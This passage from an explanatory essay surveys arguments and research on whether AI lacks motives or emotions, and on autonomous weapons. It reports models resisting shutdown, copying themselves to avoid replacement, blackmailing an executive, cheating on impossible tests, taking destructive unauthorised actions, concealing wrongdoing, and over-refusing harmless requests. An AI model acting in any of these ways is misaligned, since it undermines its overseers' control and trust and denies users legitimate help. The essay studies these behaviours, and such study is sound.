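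Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, repeats Pinker's argument and makes the stronger claim that a computer would need emotions to "want" anything. He also quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who argues that any AI that did want things would be subject to rewards and punishments, so people could punish it for behaving badly.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Evolution gave animals the instincts they need to survive and reproduce, and in our ancestors intelligence became a means to social dominance. AI didn't evolve this way and needs no survival instinct. LeCun and Zador also point to Asian elephants. The females are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without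 clear hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate.

The no-motive argument holds for much ordinary violence. According to official figures for the 2010s, about half of all homicides in England and Wales resulted from a quarrel, a loss of temper or revenge. A machine that can't feel insulted has no reason to commit such a crime. The argument is also a sound objection to films in which a computer becomes conscious and immediately hates people. VanRullen agrees that consciousness would not create a threat by itself, since adding it to a weak AI would only produce a conscious weak AI.

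But Pinker's essay also relies on an assumption that has not held up well. He expected AI to progress slowly, with people making adjustments at every stage, and thought it bizarre that anyone would build machines without safeguards. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed no confirmation, and companies have since put far more capable systems to work. The claim about motives does not depend on slow progress, but when progress is fast, people have fewer chances to discover a motive they hadn't expected.

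Shermer's claim about wanting is the weakest part of the argument. Evidence from Damasio's patients suggests that people need emotion to make decisions, but machines choose in other ways. A chess program gives each possible move a score and plays the highest-scoring one. It doesn't want to win as a person does, but it will still take your queen whenever that improves its score, and it won't lose interest during the game.

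### When people get in the way of a goal

Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, argues that a machine can do enormous harm without malice if its goals conflict with ours. People destroy ant colonies when they build houses because they want the land and are far more powerful, not because they hate ants. Torres also argues that an AI doesn't need feelings to act, just as a bulldozer doesn't need them to wreck a city when someone has jammed its throttle. But a bulldozer won't steer around someone trying to switch it off. Torres gives a better example, borrowed from the existential-risk scholar Olle Häggström, of a heat-seeking missile that changes course when its target moves.

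Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro developed this reply into a general theory that philosophers call *instrumental convergence*. Whatever its final goal, a machine is usually more likely to reach it if it keeps running, has more money and computing power, and prevents people from changing the goal. These are instrumental goals, meaning the machine pursues them for the sake of something else. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals will realise that it has to survive to complete its task.

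A machine could resist being switched off without feeling fear or ambition. Suppose that it gets 100 points for finishing its task and nothing otherwise. There is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off first, and it loses one point for the effort of disabling the switch. Its expected score is 90 if it leaves the switch alone and 99 if it disables it. A machine that only maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch.

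Small changes to the example reverse the result. If the task is so short that the chance of a shutdown is only 0.5%, leaving the switch alone is worth 99.5 points and disabling it is still worth 99. Alternatively, the operators could deduct 50 points if they catch the machine tampering. With an even chance of getting caught, disabling the switch is worth only 74 points. But if the machine hides well enough to expect to get caught only one time in ten, the figure rises to 94, and tampering is again the better choice. This is one reason people worry more about very capable systems.

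Instrumental convergence therefore depends on several assumptions. The machine must choose actions for their results over a long enough period, understand that people might interrupt it, and be able to stop them from doing so. Its goal must also not include anything that would make it accept interruption, such as a strong preference for following its operators' instructions. Sienicki and Sienicki accept the theory only under such conditions, writing that whether resources or continued operation become valuable to a system depends on the system and its constraints.

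In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the theory for idealised agents. For example, an agent might be able either to let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or to stay on and choose among four others. If the values of the five outcomes are random, then four times out of five the agent has to stay on to reach the best one. The more options it keeps by staying on, the stronger this effect is. But developers don't choose goals at random, and trained models don't always find the best plan, so the proof doesn't show how likely a real system is to resist being switched off.

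The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that an intelligent agent would pursue one goal without restraint. She told Quanta Magazine that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start collecting the world's resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. She's right about people, but they have many other goals, and they feel embarrassed about pushing to the front of a queue and guilty about hurting someone. So her example doesn't show that a machine without those feelings would be as moderate. The machine would need another source of moderation, such as a limited task, competing goals or training to accept correction.

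In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry questions the idea that AI systems have goals of their own. He argues that takeover stories treat them as agents with a single set of drives "just like us". A language model that appears to deceive someone may only be imitating deceptive people in its training data, without any interests of its own. This affects how we predict what a model will do next, because an imitator may drop a scheme halfway through, while an agent with a lasting goal will look for another way to achieve it. The distinction matters less to someone who has already been deceived, and Mitchell herself warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

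Evidence that real models resist shutdown depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. Hinton has described a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. As Quanta Magazine reports, Apollo Research had told the model to pursue its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered, then shown it a message saying that the company planned to replace it. In effect, the researchers had supplied the single-minded goal that the theory assumes. The test shows that a model given such a goal can work out that avoiding replacement would serve it, but not that models usually have such a goal.

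Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a less leading experiment in 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. No one had told o3 to protect itself, so this result fits the theory better than Apollo's test does. But developers had trained such models to solve problems, and o3 may simply have learned to get around whatever stopped it from finishing. The drop from 79 to 7 also shows that an explicit instruction can replace much, but not all, of the missing restraint.

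The OpenAI agents that evaded network restrictions and rebuilt their message board in 2026 were working in far less artificial conditions. Network access and a way to share information help with many tasks, so we can explain why the agents sought both without assuming that they were angry, ambitious or afraid.

These fears don't depend on machines being cold, either. *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligent AI, predicts that AI minds will be strange, neither coldly logical nor human. Researchers have begun to look for states that work like emotions in today's language models. If such states exist, both the psychopath argument and the no-motive argument start from a doubtful premise.

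Some emotions would also make the problem of instrumental goals worse. A machine that pitied people might refuse to hurt them even to keep itself running, but a machine that feared being switched off would have a reason to resist even when its task hardly mattered. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, thinks a machine could truly care about anything only if its own existence were precarious, as an animal's is. Such a machine would put staying alive before its owner's goals, and might refuse a trip to Mars as too risky. It would have the survival instinct that LeCun and Zador say AI doesn't need.

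## Do today's AI systems lack emotion, and would more of it make them safer?

The psychopath argument and the no-motive argument both assume that the machine has no emotion. That assumption is safe for a payment program but less safe for a language model, which learns from text that people wrote. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a character who feels guilty makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. To predict such text well, a model needs a way to keep track of emotions. Developers then train it to play a single character, the helpful assistant, but they can't write instructions for every situation. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about human reactions, much as a method actor's idea of a character's feelings affects the performance.

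### Finding emotion-like states

Anthropic's researchers looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories in which a character experiences each emotion. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats much of it on another model. For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in total. The stories couldn't use the emotion word, so a story about desperation had to convey it indirectly.

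The researchers then fed the stories back into the model. As a model reads, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, its internal activity at that point. The researchers averaged these lists over each story from the 50th token on, by which time the emotion is usually clear, and then over all the stories about the same emotion. Last, they subtracted the average for all 171 emotions. For desperation, this gives

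*v* = average activity in the desperate stories − average activity in all the stories.

The subtraction removes what the stories share, such as being short fiction. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral conversations, which probably reflect topic or style. The remaining pattern is the "emotion vector" for desperation.

Researchers can measure how strong this pattern is while the model works on something else, and they can change its strength, which is called steering. Steering replaces the model's internal activity, *h*, with *h* + *av*, where *v* is the pattern. A positive *a* strengthens the pattern and a negative *a* weakens it. The model's task, instructions and permissions stay the same, so steering comes closer than any study of people to changing only a mind's emotional make-up.

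The patterns seem to respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user told the model how much Tylenol they had taken and asked for advice. As the stated dose rose towards a lethal amount, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker, although only the number in the message had changed.

But unlike human moods, these patterns don't last. They mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is about to produce. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's when the story ends. Anthropic also found that assistant training strengthened patterns such as "broody" and "gloomy" and weakened "enthusiastic" and "exasperated", so developers can change a model's emotional profile, perhaps without intending to.

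None of this shows that Claude feels anything, as Anthropic stresses. Steering experiments can show only that a model has states with some of the effects of emotions.

### Desperation and blackmail

Anthropic tested those effects in invented scenarios. In one, the model works as an e-mail assistant at a company. It reads that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The "desperate" pattern spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided to make the threat.

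To test whether the pattern caused the decision or only accompanied it, the researchers steered the model. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate to 72%, while steering the opposite way cut it to zero. A moderate increase in "anger" also led to more blackmail, but with a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

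Reducing the model's "nervous" state also led to more blackmail, and Anthropic suggests that the model had lost some of its hesitation. This result looks most like emotional restraint, and it supports part of the psychopath argument, since weakening a state like unease made the model more dangerous. But the "desperate" results point the other way, because strengthening that emotion-like state caused the harm.

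A second set of experiments used coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" pattern grew with each failure, spiked when the model considered a cheat, and subsided once the cheat had passed the tests. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern again led to more cheating, and strengthening the "calm" pattern led to less.

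The model's writing did not reliably reflect its internal state. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", it cheated about as often, but some of its reasoning looked composed and methodical. In those cases, a supervisor who read only the text would have seen nothing unusual.

These are artificial tests of an early version of the model, and Anthropic says the released version rarely blackmails anyone. The scenario also practically gives the model a motive for blackmail and the means to carry it out. Comparing steered with unsteered runs is more informative than the 22% figure, because both used the same scenario.

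### Relaxed and destructive

In the same month, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. One part examines why an earlier version of the model sometimes took destructive actions that users had not authorised, such as deleting files without being asked or changing a live database when the user had only asked what was wrong with it.

The researchers took records of real coding sessions inside the company, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and let the model continue from there many times. Destructive actions were less likely when the model wrote out some reasoning before its next step, apparently because the reasoning drew attention to the risks.

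Steering the model toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it stop to reason less often and do more damage, while steering it toward "frustration" or "paranoia" had the opposite effects. Anthropic found the same tendency in sessions without steering, where patterns for pleasant emotions were stronger and those for unpleasant emotions weaker just before a destructive action than at similar moments when the model paused to think.

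Anthropic had not expected this. It suggests that the model may be like people in a low mood, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act. Unpleasant states might therefore make it stop and think, while pleasant ones encourage it to continue with the task. Anthropic believes such actions are much rarer and milder in the final version of the model.

### How both results can hold

The two studies seem to conflict most over calm. Increasing "calm" made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to blackmail, but increasing "peaceful", which means nearly the same thing, made Mythos Preview more likely to destroy something. The studies agree on unease. Reducing "nervous" made one model more harmful, and increasing "paranoia" made the other less harmful.

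Part of the explanation may be that these are different models, in which similar words pick out patterns with different effects. The situations also differ. The e-mail assistant is under threat and has a reason to do something drastic, while the coding agent is doing a routine job and causes damage by failing to check. An emotion-like state could affect both how attractive a harmful act is to the model and how likely the model is to hesitate before doing it.

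Suppose *u* is the chance that a harmful act comes up as a model's next step, and *c* is the chance that the model then pauses and decides against it. The chance of harm is *u*(1 − *c*). In the invented figures below, calm always halves *c*, but it lowers *u* only when the model is under pressure.

| Situation | *u* | *c* | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under threat, no steering | 80% | 50% | 40% |
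| Under threat, more calm | 10% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Routine job, no steering | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Routine job, more calm | 40% | 25% | 30% |

The same change makes the model much safer in one situation and more dangerous in the other, so there may be no general answer to whether calm makes AI safer.

Hesitation is a plausible mechanism because things other than emotion can also produce it. In Mythos Preview, strengthening patterns for the character traits "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" also increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions. And paranoia doesn't involve caring about a victim. If hesitation protects people here, pity is only one of several ways to produce it.

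The e-mail assistant, however, weighed its options before it chose blackmail, which weakens this explanation. Extra thought helps when a model has overlooked a danger, but it may not help when the model has noticed the harm and sees an advantage in it. Researchers could test this explanation by strengthening "peaceful" while making the model reason before every action. If destructive actions no longer increased, the loss of deliberation would explain the original result. If they still increased, "peaceful" must also change what the model concludes.

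A state like guilt seems to restrain Mythos Preview in some cases. Researchers used an automated method to find a feature, or internal pattern, that becomes active around unsafe and risky code. Strengthening it a lot often made the model stop and refuse, although in other settings a moderate increase in such features made misbehaviour more likely. Anthropic thinks these features represent both the act and a negative reaction to it, and that the reaction stops the model only when it is strong enough. In one training episode, a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active, but the model went ahead anyway.

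### Emotions or situations?

Both studies assume that the patterns represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the model may instead be tracking its situation, such as whether it is running out of options, whether anyone is watching, and whether it can undo its actions. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a pattern extracted from stories about desperation will also pick up "an agent with few options left". Steering would then change how the model represents its situation, and the emotion would be only a label for part of that representation.

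Peiris describes how Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" pattern grew during honest attempts, dropped when the model settled on a trivial trick, and rose briefly when the trick looked doubtful. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then replaced it as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds it odd for satisfaction to accompany a failure. This is weak evidence against emotions, because people also feel satisfied with wrong proofs they believe in. Peiris' stronger point is that "paranoia" and "perfectionist" had the same effect, although only one of them is an emotion. That makes sense if both put the model into a situation that calls for care.

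The two readings lead to different safety measures. Anthropic proposes watching for spikes in emotion patterns such as desperation as an early warning. On Peiris' reading, such a monitor could miss dangerous behaviour whose internal signs lie outside the 171 patterns. In a few rare cases, an early version of Mythos Preview covered up its own wrongdoing. Anthropic's published analysis of those cases relies on other tools, and Peiris suggests measuring the emotion patterns as well. If they stayed flat while features for concealment were active, a monitor based on emotions would have missed the cover-ups. Even if Anthropic is right about emotions, a monitor that tracks only distress would miss the destructive actions that followed pleasant states.

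The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross raise a different objection. They think a machine could have emotions without a body or consciousness, but that an emotion must both interpret a situation and temporarily reorganise the mind's activity. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They grant that Claude's patterns partly interpret situations, but argue that the patterns only change what the model writes next, as any other part of the context would, and that this falls short of a functional emotion.

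The Mythos Preview results weaken this objection a little. Steering changed whether the model stopped to reason before acting, so it affected how the model reached a decision as well as what it decided. But Anthropic's finding that the patterns follow the current text, instead of lasting through an episode, supports Goldenberg and Gross. The dispute matters for safety mainly because it affects how we predict a model's behavior. If a model has only brief, local states, an upsetting exchange in the morning won't make it reckless in the afternoon unless the text of that exchange is still in its context.

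### What other models show

Psychologists often describe emotions by *valence*, how pleasant they are, and *arousal*, how intense they are. Anger is unpleasant with high arousal, and contentment is pleasant with low arousal. In Sonnet 4.5, the main way the 171 patterns differed from one another correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. The second main way correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. Later researchers checked whether Claude is unusual.

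Hollowell used the same 171 words and 205,200 new stories on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B without assistant training. The correlation was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, but the arousal result appeared only with the full list of emotions and in the later part of the network, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studied two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with only nine stories per emotion. The correlations for valence reached 0.76 and 0.83. Those for arousal depended on which model had written the stories, reaching 0.45 with Gemma's but never more than 0.21 with Apertus's.

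These results make it likely that language models in general learn to tell pleasant from unpleasant emotions. They are weaker evidence that the models have anything like emotions. In Gemma 2, valence matched human ratings at 0.48 in the fixed numbers the model assigns to each word before processing any context, so part of the structure is word meaning. Neither study tested steering, and a pattern can exist in a model without affecting what it does.

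Three other studies did steer open models. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Llama refused 86.5% of a set of harmful requests without steering, 59.5% with higher arousal, and 93.5% with lower arousal. Higher arousal also raised how often it agreed with the user's stated political opinion from 78% to 84%, and lower arousal cut this to 61%.

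Steering may change refusals simply by changing which words the model is likely to start with. Refusals tend to start with words like "I can't", and helpful answers with words like "Here". These words have different positions in the model's internal representation of emotion, so steering towards high arousal makes "Here" more likely, and the rest of the answer follows. When the researchers froze the probabilities of 21 such words, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0% even without steering, while freezing 21 random words changed nothing. If this is the main mechanism, what looks like a change of mood is partly a change in word choice. This explanation fits chat refusals, which depend heavily on the first few words, better than it fits a coding agent deciding whether to delete a file.

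Llama's extra caution extended to harmless requests that only look risky. The strongest reduction in arousal raised refusals of these requests from 20% to 86%, though steering that strong also made much of the output abnormal. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar but small effect when users expressed emotion. Adding a sentence about the user's feelings to harmless requests raised Llama's refusals from about 17% to 21%.

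In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B's emotional state on a scale from −10 to 10. A mildly unpleasant state (−3) cut the risk of unsafe output by 52.7% compared with a neutral one, and a slightly calmer state cut it by 21.7%. Many of the effects on ability peaked at moderate levels of emotion and reversed at the extremes, as they often do in people.

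*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) found that making Llama 3.1-8B joyful made it more likely to comply with prompts designed to break its safety rules, including when the researchers simply told it to be joyful. Joy also made it more biased. Anger made its language more toxic but made it slightly better at protecting private information, perhaps because its answers were shorter. Both emotions made it less likely to correct a false claim in a question.

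The open-model results therefore match those from Mythos Preview in suggesting that pleasant states can make a model less careful. On calm, they match the results from Sonnet 4.5. But the open models are all small, and most of the tests involved answering questions, not acting in the world. Assistant training may also affect the results. Hollowell cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which three model families were about equally prone to distress before assistant training, but the training made Gemma more prone to it.

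### Should developers build emotion in?

Besides monitoring, Anthropic suggests choosing training texts that show people coping well under pressure. It warns against training models to hide signs of emotion, because they might learn to conceal the state without losing it. It also suggests that making models calmer could reduce cheating on coding tasks. The Mythos Preview results are a reason to test that idea on routine work first, since a calmer agent might also delete more, even if it cheats less.

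At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He could think of only one case in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it, a mother with her baby. He thinks that keeping a superintelligent machine submissive won't work because it will find ways around our controls. But a machine that cared about us as a mother does would not want to lose that instinct, just as most mothers would not want to stop loving their children.

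That last step makes instrumental convergence work in our favor, because a machine that tries to protect its goals will also protect the goal of caring for people. But it would protect a slightly wrong version of that goal just as firmly. If developers accidentally built a machine that cared about our safety but not our freedom, it might stop us from driving and, out of concern for us, resist any attempt to correct it.

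Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, spoke at the same conference and disagreed with Hinton's framing. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and a baby has very little agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, preferred to aim for a cooperative relationship between people and AI. Yann LeCun was more sympathetic and called the idea a simplified version of his own proposal, in which engineers build AI that can act only to achieve the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails such as empathy and submission to humans. In his view, these guardrails would work as instincts do in animals.

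Maternal care is also biased toward one's own child. A mother may harm other people to protect her child, much as the participants who felt for Sheri moved her ahead of needier children. An AI would need to care about everyone, including people whose interests conflict, and a mother's love for one baby is a poor model for that. The biggest gap is practical, because Hinton said he didn't know how to build such an instinct. His proposal describes a goal more than a method.

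In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a design for robots with feelings. They start from *homeostasis*, the way living things keep conditions such as temperature and energy within the limits they need to survive. Damasio holds that an animal senses how well this is going through its feelings. Man and Damasio therefore suggest building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots can be damaged and must look after themselves. They offer two provisional rules for a well-behaved robot: it should feel good, and it should feel empathy. Empathy would make it feel another's pain as its own, which would limit what it will do to feel good.

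In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore, with Man, Damasio and others, applied this to the fear of psychopathic machines. They argued that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions or perform sympathy, which gives them cognitive but not affective empathy and could make them sociopathic. They want machines that are vulnerable and learn to connect harm to others with harm to themselves.

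A later simulation by Naoto Yoshida and Man gives the idea some support. Simple agents had to maintain their own energy, and one could share food with another. An agent learned to help when its partner's distress also disturbed its own state, but not when it could only observe the partner's state.

A small calculation shows why this works and where it might fail. Suppose each agent wants 10 units of energy and its discomfort is the square of the shortfall. Agent A has 8 units, so its discomfort is 4, and agent B has 2 units, so its discomfort is 64. If A gives B two units, A's discomfort rises to 16 and B's falls to 36. A selfish agent will refuse. An agent that adds *w* times B's discomfort to its own will share if 28*w* is more than 12, which means *w* must be above about 0.43. But if A has only 4 units to begin with, giving away two raises its own discomfort from 36 to 64, and it will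 share only if *w* is above 1, meaning it weights B's discomfort more heavily than its own.

A vulnerable machine may therefore be kind when comfortable but selfish when in need. The blackmail tests are a warning, because the "desperate" pattern contributed to blackmail when a model faced replacement. Man and Damasio's robots would have much more at stake than the fictional e-mail assistant in those tests. A designer could set *w* very high, but would then depend on that one number staying right as the machine learned and changed. It seems safer not to give ordinary software a self that needs protecting.

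### Warmth and accuracy

Companies already train models to sound caring, which is far easier than making them care. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher at the University of Oxford measured one downside of this training. They took five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, and trained each on about 1,600 real conversations in which the answers had been rewritten to be warmer without changing their content. They compared the warm and original versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

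The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, on average. The gap grew to about 12 points when the user said they were sad. It was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and the warm models often erred by agreeing with that belief. At that rate, if 1,000 people asked about a symptom and mentioned a mistaken theory of its cause, the warm model would give a wrong answer to roughly 110 more of them than the original would.

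The researchers also trained some of the models to be cold, using the same conversations. The cold models did about as well as the originals and sometimes better, so the errors came from warmth and not from retraining itself. The warm models still scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably not notice the problem.

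People also soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, and a model may learn that habit along with the friendly tone. The joyful Llama's tendency to leave false claims uncorrected fits this explanation. However, the training rewarded only warmth. Good doctors are kind while correcting mistakes, and a developer who rewarded a model for doing both might lose less accuracy.

This finding counts against warmth as a safety measure much more than against care. Christov-Moore and colleagues could even cite it in their favour, because they warned about systems that act sympathetic without real concern. But they have yet to show that their alternative works in a language model, and a developer trying to train real concern into one would face the same measurement problem. Human raters see only the model's answers and may well score a comforting falsehood as caring.

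Hesitation is easier to observe. A developer can count how often an agent stops to check before it deletes something, and can reward that directly. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's emotion patterns were mostly similar before and after assistant training, but its patterns for rigour were stronger afterwards. The rigour patterns reduced destructive actions, as frustration and paranoia did, but without the risks of a frustrated or paranoid agent. Too much caution causes problems too, as Llama's refusals of harmless requests show, so developers would also need to count how often the agent stops for no good reason.

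## Would machines without fear, anger or pity make war more deadly?

A soldier at a military checkpoint may have to decide whether to fire at an approaching car before knowing if it will brake. Waiting may get the soldier killed if the car carries a bomb, but firing early may kill a family. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack, would make the same decision without fear for itself or pity for the people in the car.

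### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks engineers can build robots that don't act out of fear, anger, frustration or revenge, and that such robots could eventually behave more humanely in battle than soldiers do. He argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that these robots would be worth having even if they still made mistakes, as long as they harmed fewer civilians than people do.

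A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until its target is confirmed. It won't avenge a dead comrade. Arkin also thinks it would be less likely to ignore evidence that doesn't fit its expectations, as people under stress often do. His example is the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew believed a fighter was diving at them, although the ship's instruments showed the aircraft climbing. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, adds that robots working alongside soldiers could monitor everyone's behavior on the battlefield.

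He has also designed a way to make a robot follow the law. Before the robot fires, a separate program called the ethical governor checks the proposed attack against the laws of war and the mission's orders. The robot can fire only if the orders require the attack, no rule forbids it, and the program estimates that the harm to civilians would not be out of proportion to the military gain.

Even Arkin, the best-known defender of soldiers without emotions, wanted the robot to have an emotion-like state that would restrain it, much as a conscience does. He and his colleague Patrick Ulam gave it a number called "guilt", which rises whenever an attack does more unintended damage than the robot predicted. As guilt passes set levels, the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons, and eventually of all of them, until the mission ends.

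Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes Arkin's description of these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Writing the rules is easier than building a robot that can recognize when they apply. A governor can forbid attacks on civilians, but the robot still has to tell a fighter from a shepherd with a rifle, or see that a wounded man is trying to surrender. If frightened soldiers wrongly fired on 5 of every 1,000 harmless cars at a checkpoint, a calm robot that wrongly fired on 8 would kill more civilians.

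Armies can also remove fear for one's own life while leaving the decision to a person, since someone who flies a drone from another continent is in no danger. But in February 2010 a drone crew in Nevada watched an Afghan convoy for hours and reported it as hostile, and American helicopters then killed as many as 23 civilians. The crew was physically safe but eager to protect American troops nearby. The case is therefore evidence against relying on safety alone to prevent mistakes, and it fits Arkin's worry about people seeing what they expect.

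### What troops told the US Army

Arkin's evidence that soldiers could behave more ethically comes largely from an Army survey in Iraq, in which 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines answered anonymous questionnaires between August and October 2006. Harben (2007) explains in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that commanders had asked the survey team to study ethical behaviour so that they could improve training.

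Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect, the Sun Journal reported. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* reports that 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants or damaged property unnecessarily. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

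Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as those with low levels to report mistreating noncombatants, which is the result closest to Arkin's argument. The same was true of troops who had seen a lot of combat, so anger may account for only part of the difference. Even if anger accounts for all of it, most of the mistreatment would remain after the angriest troops were calmed. For example, if a third of troops are very angry and mistreat noncombatants twice as often as the rest, lowering their anger to the others' level would prevent a quarter of all cases.

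The survey also compares soldiers with other soldiers, not with robots, and training them better may be a cheaper remedy than replacing them. In 2011 Christopher Warner and colleagues reported on a US brigade in Iraq whose leaders used film clips to discuss ethical problems with their troops. The share of soldiers who admitted to damaging private property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% before the training to 5.0% afterwards. The study had no untrained comparison group, and some soldiers may just have learned which answer their leaders wanted. But the result fits a remark by the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, that troops with good leaders may have a bad thought without acting on it.

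### Pity and refusal

Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that removing emotion would remove one of the best protections civilians have. In one example, a frightened mother runs towards her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may recognise her fear and their game, while a robot may detect two armed people and a third person charging. But a tired soldier with a second to decide could make the same mistake, and a robot could wait and look again because it has no life to lose.

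The My Lai massacre in Vietnam supports both sides. In March 1968 American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed villagers, a few weeks after mines and booby traps had killed and wounded men in their company. Revenge was probably one motive, and a robot would not have had it. But an American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing villagers, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and had the villagers flown to safety. Officers had also led the soldiers to expect only enemies in the village. If a commander had given robots the same assumption, they might have killed everyone without anger, and none would have intervened as Thompson did.

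Pity can also save people whom the law allows soldiers to kill. Paul Scharre, the former Army Ranger who popularised the idea of flash wars, recalls a girl of five or six who circled his sniper team in Afghanistan with some goats, apparently reporting its position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre argues that the law of war allowed the team to shoot her because she was acting as a scout, but nobody suggested it. The soldiers didn't need a rule against firing on children to spare her. An engineer could give a machine that rule, much as one line of code could protect the patient with a ventilator in the electricity example, but would have to think of it beforehand.

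Human Rights Watch also worries about governments that use weapons against their own people. Such a government needs soldiers who will fire, and some soldiers refuse. If an order has to pass through ten officers and each has a 10% chance of blocking it, the order has only a 35% chance of getting through. In practice, though, a government can often replace the officers who refuse. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders took over and the army killed at least hundreds of people.

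Robots could also have rules against unlawful orders, and Arkin's governor would work that way. They might even refuse more reliably than soldiers, who risk prison or execution. But whoever owns the robots can rewrite the rules and send the same software update to 10,000 copies. A dictator can threaten or dismiss a general but can't change his conscience this way.

For this reason, the number of deaths depends on who controls the robots as well as how the robots behave in a particular fight. It also depends on how often governments fight. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, warned in a 2013 report that leaders might go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of their own citizens. If robots halve civilian deaths in each operation but governments launch three times as many operations, total civilian deaths will rise by half. Nobody has good data for either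 number, so Arkin's prediction that robots will save civilians and his critics' prediction that they will kill more are both guesses.

### Would fewer deaths be enough?

Heyns accepted much of Arkin's case about emotion. He wrote that robots would not usually act out of revenge, panic or spite, and would not torture or rape unless someone programmed them to. He still called for a halt to their development until countries had agreed on rules, partly because he thought a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies.

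This objection would apply even if the robots had a perfect safety record. Suppose a village faces a 2% chance per year of a mistaken attack if soldiers patrol it and a 1% chance if robots do. The villagers would have a strong reason to choose the robots, but they could still think they were being treated with less respect. Like Weizenbaum's objection to machine judges, this is a claim about which decisions people should make.

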